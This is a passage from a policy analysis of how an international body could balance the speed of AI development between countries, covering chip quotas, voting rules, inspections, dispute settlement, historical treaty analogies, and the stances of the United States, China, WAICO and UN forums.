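| Voting rule | Where it comes from | What would happen to the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote per country | UN General Assembly | Following countries could pass it alone |
| Votes weighted mainly by economic size, with 85% needed | International Monetary Fund, for major decisions | The United States could block it with its 16% |
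| Separate majorities of two groups | International Coffee Organization | Leading and following countries would both have to agree |
| Agreement of a small council | Draft by Scher and colleagues | The United States or China could block it |
| Two-thirds majority, with protected groups | International Seabed Authority | Three members of a protected group of four could block it |

The seabed rule looks the most promising. The Seabed Authority's council has 36 members, and the countries with the most at stake sit in groups of four, such as the largest consumers of the minerals and the largest investors in mining them. A decision fails if most of a group opposes it. If the four largest users of compute formed such a group, the United States and China would need a third member to block a decision, even if they voted together. The council's developing countries also form a group, so the largest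 users of compute could not pass a rule that most of those countries opposed.

Bayer would let governments veto the founding standards but not their technical enforcement. The United States could therefore refuse to accept a cap, but once it had accepted one, it could not block a finding that it had exceeded the cap.

Numbers written into the treaty would quickly go out of date, because sales of computing power double about every nine months and parliaments can take years to ratify an amendment. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers without a new ratification. The change binds every member if two thirds vote for it, including majorities of both developing and developed countries. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change some limits at once if waiting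 were dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. A body that balances the speed of AI development needs this emergency power less, because a gap between countries rarely becomes an emergency within a month.

The drafters also have to choose between limiting the total number of operations and limiting operations per second, a distinction made in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). A chip quota limits operations per second. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, and twice as many in 200. A country with a small quota could therefore still train a large model by taking longer. Delaying the model without preventing it would leave a serious loophole in a safety treaty, but it is roughly what a treaty about the speed of development is meant to do.

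### Inspection

Self-reporting is the cheapest way to check on members, but they may report late. Under the Paris Agreement, countries write their own climate plans, and Finke notes that only 57 of 194 had submitted their latest plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. A country that had exceeded a chip quota would have even less reason to report on time.

Trager and colleagues propose that governments regulate their own companies and that an international organisation check the governments. Leading countries might prefer this because foreign inspectors would not enter their laboratories. A small country without a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. If this system were used to enforce a quota, however, the other members would have to trust the American government to count American chips.

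In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) favours checking the data centres themselves, at first remotely. An inspector can send a coded message to a chip and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This helps catch smuggling but doesn't reveal who is renting the chip.

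Scher and colleagues add "challenge inspections" of suspected sites. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the United States and China would both have to approve each one, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. To compensate, the draft encourages both to use their own satellites and intelligence services, and gives them, but not countries such as Kenya and Peru, everything the technical body learns.

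The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for inspections. When one member requests a "challenge inspection" of another, it goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments fear looking foolish if they accuse a rival and the inspectors find nothing.

### Judges who can't be blocked

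The WTO had one of the strongest court systems in international law until a single member disabled it. A government that thinks another has broken the rules must first try to settle the matter, normally for up to 60 days. If that fails, a panel of experts hears the case. Its ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so the loser can't block it.

But the loser can appeal, and members appoint the seven appeal judges by consensus. From 2017 the United States refused to approve new ones, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers and missed deadlines. By December 2019 too few remained to hear new cases. A country that loses can now stop a ruling from becoming binding by appealing, as the United States did over its steel tariffs.

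Under the WTO's rules, no member can block a ruling on its own, but any member can block the appointment of appeals judges. A treaty for the proposed body could let judges stay until their successors arrive, elect them by majority, or make the panel's ruling final whenever the appeals court can't sit. The European Union, China and other WTO members have set up a substitute appeals system among themselves, but the United States has not joined it.

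Even a working court may do little for a small country. In 2005, Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling. Two years later, arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by withholding protection for American intellectual property worth up to $21 million a year. This put little pressure on the United States, and a decade later the two governments still had not settled. A following country that won a case about chips would need the body, or many members together, to enforce the ruling.

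### Penalties and money

The most obvious penalty is to stop chip deliveries. Belfield argues that this would work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't rely on a stockpile for long. But the penalty would hurt a following country much more than China, which makes some of its own chips, or the United States, whose companies design most of the world's chips.

Under Trager and colleagues' plan, members might have to enforce the trade barriers against uncertified countries to keep their own certificates. This addresses a common weakness of sanctions, that each government would rather leave the burden to others. But that burden might be severe for a following country. If the United States lost its certificate, for example, Peru might have to stop buying from the American cloud companies its hospitals use.

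A body that sets quotas could also use the milder penalty of subtracting any excess from a country's next allowance. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country lost 1.3 tonnes of its next emissions allowance for each tonne over its limit. Canada, which was going to miss its target by a wide margin, left the protocol before the penalty applied.

Whoever pays for the body will have power over it. In 2011 the United States stopped paying its 22% share of the budget of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, because the agency had admitted Palestine. Scher and colleagues propose that the council members, initially the United States and China, pay all the body's costs. It would then depend entirely for money on the two countries it most needs to control.

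A levy would be a more independent source of money. If the body kept 1% of a chip levy that raised $25 billion a year, it would have $250 million a year, roughly the WTO's budget. Belfield reports that a French government commission proposed a similar "1% AI" scheme to fund computing in developing countries.

### Three designs and their effect on the gap

Erdélyi and Goldsmith would start their International Artificial Intelligence Organization as an informal forum in a neutral country, partly because governments are reluctant to share secrets or give up decisions on national security. An existing body such as the OECD or UNESCO could serve as the forum. Binding powers might come later, as they did when the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade became the WTO.

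That change took from 1948 to 1995. Until the forum had such powers, leading countries could carry on as before. Countries behind them would gain a voice and perhaps some protection, since Erdélyi and Goldsmith think non-binding rules can shield weak states from pressure by strong ones. Erdélyi and Goldsmith want the benefits of innovation to be widely shared but propose no specific way to narrow the gap between countries.

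Ho and colleagues divide the work into eight functions and assign them to four possible bodies. A scientific commission would assess AI's opportunities and risks, and a governance organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A third body would give countries access to advanced AI, and a fourth would do safety research. The commission could also publish an agreed estimate of the gap between countries, which a quota would need.

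Their access body could also affect the balance. They suggest that a neutral group of countries with its own powerful AI might make falling behind less dangerous. Peru, for example, would not have to match the United States if it could rely on a strong shared system. Access could be a reward for accepting the governance organisation's rules, but a country that depended on the shared system might find it hard to object to them later.

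Belfield's plan would do the most to control who gets chips. An agency modelled on the IAEA would set safety standards, inspect data centres and help members share the benefits of AI. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would then bar large exports of advanced chips to countries that did not meet the standards. A register could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

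A following country could buy chips if it met the standards, but would fall further behind if it didn't. The United States and its allies would also pool their largest training runs in a joint project, which would narrow the gaps among them but might widen the gap with everyone else. Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency, and acknowledges that critics may say the chips agreement creates an unfair divide, as they have said of the nuclear agreement it is modelled on.

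### The nuclear bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, the five countries that already had them promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and to pursue disarmament.

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. The treaty has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons while preserving the inequality between countries, since the five original nuclear powers still have their weapons.

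The Carnegie Endowment attributes much of the success of nuclear controls to the two superpowers, which feared each other's weapons enough to cooperate. Countries that wanted reactors had no other supplier at the time, so they had to accept strict conditions. With AI, the United States and China compete to supply the rest of the world. If the United States attached strict conditions to its technology, a customer could turn to China.

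Uranium is also easier to inspect than chips would be. Most reactor fuel is enriched to between 3% and 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. But the same AI chips can train a model that reads X-rays or one that breaks into computers. The bargain would also have to change. Under the nuclear treaty, countries that are behind agree to restraint and leading countries agree to share technology, whereas a body that balanced AI development would need leading countries to do both.

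### Compulsory sharing on the seabed

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, signed in 1982, came closer to what the proposed body would do. It treats the minerals of the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind, and it created the International Seabed Authority to manage them. A company that applied to mine had to propose two areas of similar value, and the Authority would reserve one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The applicant also had to sell its technology to the Enterprise on fair terms if the Enterprise couldn't buy it elsewhere. Limits on seabed production protected countries that mined the same metals on land.

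The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the convention. In 1994, governments agreed to drop the production limits and the compulsory technology transfer, so the Enterprise would have to find technology on the open market or through joint ventures. Britain and Germany then joined. The United States never ratified the convention, although the changes met most of its objections. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters.

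The reserved areas remained after the changes of 1994. Giving up a second mining area probably harmed companies less than handing over their methods, since a rival that learned the methods could compete with them everywhere. For the same reason, AI companies might accept a levy on new chips more readily than an order to share their algorithms.

But the seabed was an easier case. Nobody was mining it commercially in 1982, and by the end of 2025 the Authority still had not approved any commercial mining, so mining companies gave up only possible future profits. AI companies would lose chips they had already planned to use.

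### Coffee quotas

From 1963, a series of International Coffee Agreements gave exporting countries quotas to keep prices up. Importing members helped enforce the quotas by refusing coffee without a certificate. The United States, the largest importer, accepted higher prices partly because it feared that poverty in Latin America would lead to communism.

The International Coffee Agreement's quotas did not cover sales to non-member countries. Exporters sold their surplus there at large discounts, and some of it was smuggled back into member countries with false papers. Drinkers also increasingly preferred the milder coffees of Central America, whose growers wanted larger quotas, but Brazil refused to reduce its share of about 30%. By 1989 the Cold War was ending, and the United States had less reason to pay extra for coffee. The members failed to agree on new shares and suspended the quotas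 that July. Prices fell by roughly half within months.

A compute quota would face similar problems. Companies would rent chips in countries outside the treaty, and countries whose AI industries were growing quickly would object to shares based on past use. A quota would be easier to enforce on chips than on coffee, because advanced chips pass through a few packaging plants, while coffee grows in dozens of countries. But coffee exporters accepted quotas because scarcity raised their income. Nvidia and TSMC are the companies best placed to enforce a cap on the largest chip buyers, and they would have reason to want it to fail because it would reduce their sales.

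### Battleship ratios

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.7:1.7. The five countries scrapped dozens of ships and agreed not to start building new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. To make the lower limit easier for Japan to accept, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on some of their Pacific islands.

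Japan had asked for 3.5 to America's 5, but American codebreakers were reading its diplomats' telegrams and knew it would settle for 3. A leading country might one day use AI to read other countries' diplomatic messages.

The treaty prevented a battleship race for more than a decade. But it limited the size of cruisers and not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers until a second treaty limited those too in 1930. There were no inspectors, and the British discovered that an Italian cruiser was heavier than the treaty allowed when it went to Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. Many Japanese officers had always resented the lower ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the treaty. Finke still considers the treaty a relative success, but would leave a right of withdrawal out of an AI treaty if no outsider could realistically catch up.

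If a treaty limited only chips, countries could compete through better algorithms instead, just as they competed in cruisers after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships. That treaty required two years' notice to withdraw, which gave rivals time to respond because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign spies could watch. World sales of computing power, by comparison, grow about sixfold in two years.

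The size of China's share may matter less than whether its government considers the share fair. China has added about a seventh as much compute as the United States since 2022, so a ratio of 5 to 3 in favor of the United States would greatly improve China's position. Its government might still object, since Japan's navy came to regard the same ratio, set by the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, as an insult.

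### An American company rents chips in Malaysia

Suppose the treaty lets the United States add 12 million H100-equivalents in a year, and chips count toward the quota of the user's country, wherever they are located. By October the register shows that the United States has added 11.9 million. A data centre operator in Malaysia then reports that an Irish company is renting another 300,000. Chinese officials believe the Irish company belongs to an American AI developer. If they are right, the United States is 200,000 over its quota.

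China complains to the body. Under the timetable that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. It replies that the Irish company is a separate business with customers in Asia, so the chips count against Ireland. China disputes this, pointing out that the company has twelve employees.

China asks for an inspection. If the United States could veto it, the case would probably end here, but under the chemical weapons rule the inspection goes ahead and Malaysia opens the data centre. The inspectors find the 300,000 chips and examine the operator's billing and network records. For six weeks, 250,000 of the chips have been working together day and night, which suggests a single large training run. The other 50,000 are answering customers' requests. The inspectors can establish this without seeing the model or its training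 data, but they need Ireland's help to find out who owns the company. Scher and colleagues' draft covers a case like this for banned research. If a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, each government is responsible for its part.

The ownership records confirm China's suspicion, but the American developer insists its Irish subsidiary is independent. The judges have to work quickly. In 90 days, 250,000 chips could perform about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, so the run may finish in another seven weeks, while WTO panels often take more than a year. The judges could order the operator to pause the run until they decide, but at $2 per chip-hour, a pause would waste $12 million of computing time a day, and someone would have to pay for it if the United States won. They decide the evidence isn't strong enough for a pause, and the developer finishes its model.

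Two months later the judges rule that the 250,000 chips were American and the other 50,000 Irish. The United States has therefore used 12.15 million, or 150,000 too many. It appeals, but the appeals court is short of judges, and the treaty's drafters, with the WTO in mind, let rulings stand in that case. At the Kyoto rate of 1.3, the United States loses 195,000 chips from its next allowance. If that allowance is 24 million, the penalty equals about three days' purchases, which is little to give up for a frontier model. The judges could also order the developer to delete the model, but no inspector could be sure that every copy was gone.

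If the United States refuses to accept even this penalty, the body could ask the packaging plants in Taiwan to hold back the 195,000 chips. Taiwan would probably decline because it relies on American weapons for its defence. The body could much more easily punish the Malaysian operator, which failed to check who owned its customer, by stopping its chip deliveries. Malaysia, a following country, would then bear most of the punishment for a leading country's breach.

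The treaty could prevent this by requiring each leading country to deposit chips in the shared pool when it joined. The chips would be held in data centres outside that country's control, so the body could award 195,000 of the American chips to other members without Taiwan's help.

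## Whether leading countries would join

Countries join treaties voluntarily, and the proposed body would most need the consent of the United States and China, which it would also ask to give something up. Countries such as Kenya and Peru might gladly join, but their membership would not slow AI development in the United States or China.

Countries that trail in AI could write a treaty without the leaders. In 2017, 122 countries voted at the UN for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which took effect in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined.

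### What a signature would cost

Suppose that joining would cost a leading country 30 units of advantage, counting lost income, military strength and influence together. Suppose also that the body would cut the chance of a conflict from 10% to 5%, and that the conflict would cost the leader 400 units. The leader's gain from the lower risk is then:

(10% − 5%) × 400 = 20

Joining leaves the leader 10 units worse off. A government that considers only its own country's interests will refuse unless other countries offer it something worth more than 10 units.

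These numbers are invented, and real officials would disagree about all of them. If the conflict would cause a loss of 600 units, the leader breaks even without any offer. If the leader's advisers think the body would lower the risk by only two percentage points, the gain shrinks to 8 and the other countries have to offer more than 22. An adviser who believes war is most likely when a challenger catches up might expect the body to raise the risk, and would want an offer of more than 30.

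Other countries would also suffer in such a conflict. If they would lose 1,000 units altogether, the same five-point cut in risk is worth 50 to them, so they could pay the leader 11 and still gain 39. But Peru, like every other country, would benefit from the lower risk whether or not it paid its share. The economist Scott Barrett analyzed this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and found that when countries can leave at will, a treaty tends to attract many members only if it achieves little more than they would have achieved without it.

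Environmental treaties give some idea of how much expected costs and benefits affect a country's decision to join. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates for two of them. The United States could expect more than $3.5 trillion in benefits from the ozone treaty at a cost of about $21 billion, but only $12 billion in benefits from the Kyoto Protocol at a cost of $325 billion. The country helped lead the negotiations for the ozone treaty and never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Nobody has comparable estimates for balancing the speed of AI development.

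The calculation changes if the leader's rival also accepts limits. Suppose that 20 of the 30 units come from losing ground to the rival, and that this loss disappears if both slow down equally. Suppose also that the risk of conflict falls only if both comply. If the rival complies, the leader gives up 10 and gains 20. If the rival cheats, the leader loses 30 and gains nothing. With q as the probability that the rival complies, joining pays if:

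10 × q − 30 × (1 − q) > 0

which means that q must be above 75%. Better inspections could raise the leader's confidence past that point without anyone paying it.

This works best for limits that keep the leader ahead, but a body that balanced development would slow the United States more than China. Part of the 20 units would be lost even if China kept every promise, so the United States has more reason to accept a freeze than a narrowing of the gap.

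### What other countries could offer

Countries other than the United States and China produce more than half of the world's output, so access to their markets is valuable. They could let AI companies from member countries sell freely and tax or restrict companies from non-member countries. But American companies already sell in most of these markets, so the offer of free access would in practice be a threat to shut them out.

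The United States has escalated in response to smaller threats. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In August he threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries with similar taxes. A government whose hospitals run on American chips can't easily defy such threats. A large group of countries could, but each member would be tempted to keep its own market open and keep the better services.

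Minerals have worked as leverage at least once. In October 2025 China announced broad new controls on exports of rare earths, a market it dominates. Within weeks China and the United States agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. No following country has comparable leverage over AI. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines roughly three quarters of the world's cobalt and introduced export quotas that same month, but most cobalt goes into batteries, so an embargo would hurt car makers long before it hurt Nvidia.

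Countries with spare electricity can offer sites for data centres, which leading countries badly want. But more electricity and minerals would help the leader build faster, and the treaty is meant to slow it down. Negotiators could instead ask less of leading countries, as was done in 1994 when compulsory technology transfer was dropped from the seabed mining rules. Leading countries would then be more willing to sign, but the treaty would be less useful to the countries that wanted the technology.

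Safety commitments avoid this problem. Countries behind the leaders could promise to check who rents chips in their data centres, report accidents, and refuse to host developers who move abroad to escape testing. An American government that regulated its own companies would then worry less about losing them to a country with looser rules. Some of these countries are already interested. Finland and Norway launched an appeal on 21 September 2026 for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and the exploration of an international institution. Twenty-two leaders supported it at launch, according to a Norwegian government count cited in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026).

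Export licences already give the United States much of what the offer promises, which makes the offer less valuable. Since November, a data centre in Malaysia that wants advanced American chips may have to satisfy American officials about its Chinese customers, whether or not there is a treaty. The licences don't cover data centres that run on Huawei's chips, so a promise to check those centres' customers too would give the United States something new.

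### What the United States has said

The Trump administration has opposed international control of AI since its first weeks. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

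In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations. A month later the General Assembly approved the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, offered partner countries what he called "innovation sovereignty". According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he meant that a country should aim to contribute to the next breakthroughs and not try to build every part of the supply chain at home. This would do little to reassure Peru, which fears that someone else might cut it off.

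*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials planned to press other G20 members, before the group's summit in Miami this December, not to create new oversight bodies. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said that AI was bigger than the industrial revolution and he would not stifle it, but that the Department of Justice would watch it closely (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He has also called concerns about AI risks a "hoax" (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026).

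A government with these views would weigh membership very differently. It expects the body to reduce risk little or not at all, and it objects to foreign control in itself, even if the rules suit American companies. A better offer on minerals would probably not change that. The administration doesn't object to all international verification, though. In his 2025 speech to the UN General Assembly, Trump proposed using AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons, a ban that reduces a danger without restricting an American lead.

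American companies are more open to the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both urged governments to cooperate when they addressed the Security Council in September. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) notes that the body sought by Germany, Canada and others resembled one that Anthropic had proposed. Both proposals are about safety, however, and neither company has asked for rules that would help China catch up.

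A later president might want to join, but a treaty needs two thirds of the votes in the Senate. The president can sometimes avoid this with an executive agreement, but the next president can cancel it. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. An American promise about chips might last only four years. That is a problem for China, which would have to trust the promise, and for a Kenyan university planning around a guaranteed supply.

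### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's government speaks much more warmly of international rules. It does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). It has also created its own intergovernmental organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. For a year, no country formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance. Dominica signed on 30 July and seven more countries the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign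 Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 members.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia, including Russia | Russia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Pakistan, Oman, China, Myanmar, Laos, Cambodia, Malaysia, Indonesia | Iran, Vietnam, Brunei |
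| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half of the world's land and people. Their share of the world's population is closer to 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two fifths of that. The list does not include the United States, its main Asian allies, India, Nigeria or any member of the European Union.

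Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's parliament ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, according to Xinhua, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO now had 38 founding members. He also made clear that China was still setting up the organisation.

The agreement establishes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO is not part of the UN, and any state may join it. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council can also admit other states and organisations as observers and set up working groups.

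SESEC describes three priorities for WAICO. The first is to build members' abilities through training, joint research, technological cooperation and policy exchanges. China announced 5,000 training places for developing countries at the same conference. The second is to match supply with demand, so that a Kenyan hospital that needs software to read X-rays might find a Chinese company that makes it. WAICO also wants members to develop open-source AI together. The third is to help the UN achieve its development goals and carry out the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation.

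WAICO has no power over the speed of AI development. *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) calls it a cooperation body, not a rule-making one. It has a treaty and member states, but its priorities include no quotas, levies or duty to share chips. If China doubled its computing power next year and Zambia's stayed the same, Zambia would have no claim against China.

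WAICO would influence trade through technical standards. Harmonising them is one of its main functions, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a regional communications body to which Russia belongs. WTO members must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, and WTO judges have held that a body setting such standards must be open to all WTO members. Since WAICO says any state can join, China could argue that WAICO's standards qualify. An American company might then have to explain why Indonesia should admit a model that failed a WAICO test. China's argument might fail, because WTO members also expect standard-setters to be impartial, and WAICO has yet to publish a standard.

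China's membership in WAICO is weak evidence that it would join a body that slowed its own AI development. China gave up almost nothing in chips or models by joining, and it gained a headquarters, goodwill and a chance to shape standards. A cap that slowed only the United States would suit China. Nobody knows whether it would accept a cap that also applied to Huawei's production.

### Two readings of WAICO

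President Xi Jinping called WAICO an answer to the call of the "Global South", a common name for poorer countries. Guterres told the same conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). On this reading, WAICO gives poorer countries what richer ones have mostly failed to provide. A ministry in Lusaka, for example, would get trained staff, working software and a vote in an organisation that any of its neighbours could join.

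WAICO can also be read as a way for China to recruit customers. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), from a Chinese financial news service, links WAICO to Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, through which China has financed ports, railways and power stations abroad, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's proposals would get little attention without its impressive models. Just before the conference opened, the Chinese company Moonshot AI drew attention with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

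Chinese training programs can build a country's skills and also create demand for Chinese technology. Suppose 200 Zambian engineers train in Shanghai on Chinese models and Huawei chips. Zambia would have 200 more trained engineers, and some of what they learned would be useful anywhere. But when their ministry next buys a system, they will probably recommend the one they know. Microsoft has offered cheap software to schools for decades with much the same result.

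It will be easier to tell which reading fits better once WAICO is operating. Its independence would be more believable if several members shared the cost, if the Council could outvote China, and if the training also covered American and European systems. If China pays for everything and chooses the staff, WAICO will mostly do what China wants. Members can limit that risk by dealing with both China and the United States, and Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia do a lot of business with American technology companies.

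### What following countries asked for at the UN

According to Bangladesh's foreign minister, 128 delegations raised AI at the UN in September 2026, up from five in 2022. Many wanted a say in the rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said every state should have had the chance to shape them. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, which could bind countries that ratified it, and said it was long overdue. The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister objected to receiving standards that developing countries had hardly helped to write.

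Others asked for resources. Bangladesh's prime minister wanted technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Congolese and South African delegations linked AI to their minerals, and South Africa wanted more of them processed in Africa. South Korea proposed a hub to ensure no country missed out on AI's basic benefits.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, addressed the speed of AI development most directly. He took calls to pace frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A treaty might, for example, require an approved laboratory to test every developer before it could train a very large model. If all the approved laboratories were in the United States, Britain and China, a Pakistani company would need foreign permission to attempt what American companies had already done. The treaty could reduce this danger by approving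 laboratories in more countries and letting members appeal when a test took too long.

Several governments were wary of any restrictions. Nigeria refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia". Argentina promised not to regulate in advance and offered AI companies tax incentives. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. That position is more compatible with guaranteeing countries a supply of chips than with an international limit on chips.

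None of the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix collected proposes a limit on how far ahead a leading country may be. Countries that are behind want access and a vote, and some want safety rules. A diplomat seeking support for such a limit would first have to convince the countries it was meant to help.

Governments also disagree about which forum to use. In November a UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft mostly supported existing UN work on civilian AI and contained no quotas. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, the European Union complained that it pre-empted another UN process, and Canada's objections were mainly procedural. Norway voted against it two months after launching its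 own appeal for control of AI. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poor countries to take part in the next round of talks. This much disagreement over a draft without quotas suggests that a binding treaty on chips is a long way off.

### What the UN's panel and Dialogue may decide

The General Assembly created two institutions for AI in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report. The Assembly told the panel to inform policy without prescribing it and to leave out military uses. The panel could therefore estimate the development gap, but it could not recommend a quota or assess the military gap between the United States and China.

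The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, and its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary in September. Protecting children from harm by AI stood out among the shared concerns, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The second meeting is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs should try to reach "common understandings" on priorities for international governance. The Center warns that including every country makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum. Compute could become one of the priorities, but the Dialogue has no power to allocate it.

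Governments will also review the Global Digital Compact in 2027. Schoemaker, who works at the United Nations University, argues that much depends on how broad the review is. A narrow review would only check progress on the Compact's own promises, while a broad one could compare WAICO, the American-led clubs and the UN's own schemes in a forum where every affected country has a seat. He also suggests that countries review each other's policies, as they already do for human rights. If these reviews covered chip exports, the United States and China would have to explain their restrictions in public, though nobody could force them to change anything.

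The UN could do most to narrow the AI gap between countries through its proposed Global Fund for AI, which has a target of $3 billion. At $30,000 each, that would buy 100,000 advanced chips, or about 0.6% of the world's AI computing power. Alternatively, it could rent a shared pool of 50,000 chips for a little over four years. Leading countries wouldn't have to slow their own AI development, and the fund could start without American money if enough other countries contributed.

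### Clubs, regional pools and bilateral deals

Governments can also cooperate without including every country. In Pax Silica, a group launched in December 2025, the United States works with partners such as Japan, South Korea and Britain to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs for AI. Its members already trust each other and each gets something it wants, but if they shared chips only among themselves, the gap between them and other countries would probably widen.

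Schoemaker describes such groups as workable for countries with something to trade, while the rest wait to be admitted. Those let in later must accept terms they did not set, so he regards them as still dependent, though with better access. Members would also face a danger if an American club and a Chinese one became equally strong, because close rivals take the most risks in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

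A club of countries that excluded the two leaders would be more useful for providing a floor. The 22 governments whose leaders backed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal could rent the pool of 50,000 chips for about $32 million a year each. They could reserve part of it for Kenya and Peru, and they wouldn't need a US Senate vote. Most of the chips would still be American designs, so the US government could object to particular users, but it might have little reason to if the club vetted users carefully.

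Regional pooling has similar advantages, and neighbouring countries often have the same needs. Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador all have Quechua speakers, and Kenya and Tanzania could share a Swahili model. The European Union announced plans in 2025 for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip were as powerful as an H100, all five together would have roughly 3% of the world's current AI computing power.

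In theory, countries other than the United States and China could pool much more compute, since together they have received more of the AI compute added since 2022 than China has. But American companies own much of it and won't hand it to a common project just because the host governments ask. African countries have so little that they would mostly be pooling future purchases.

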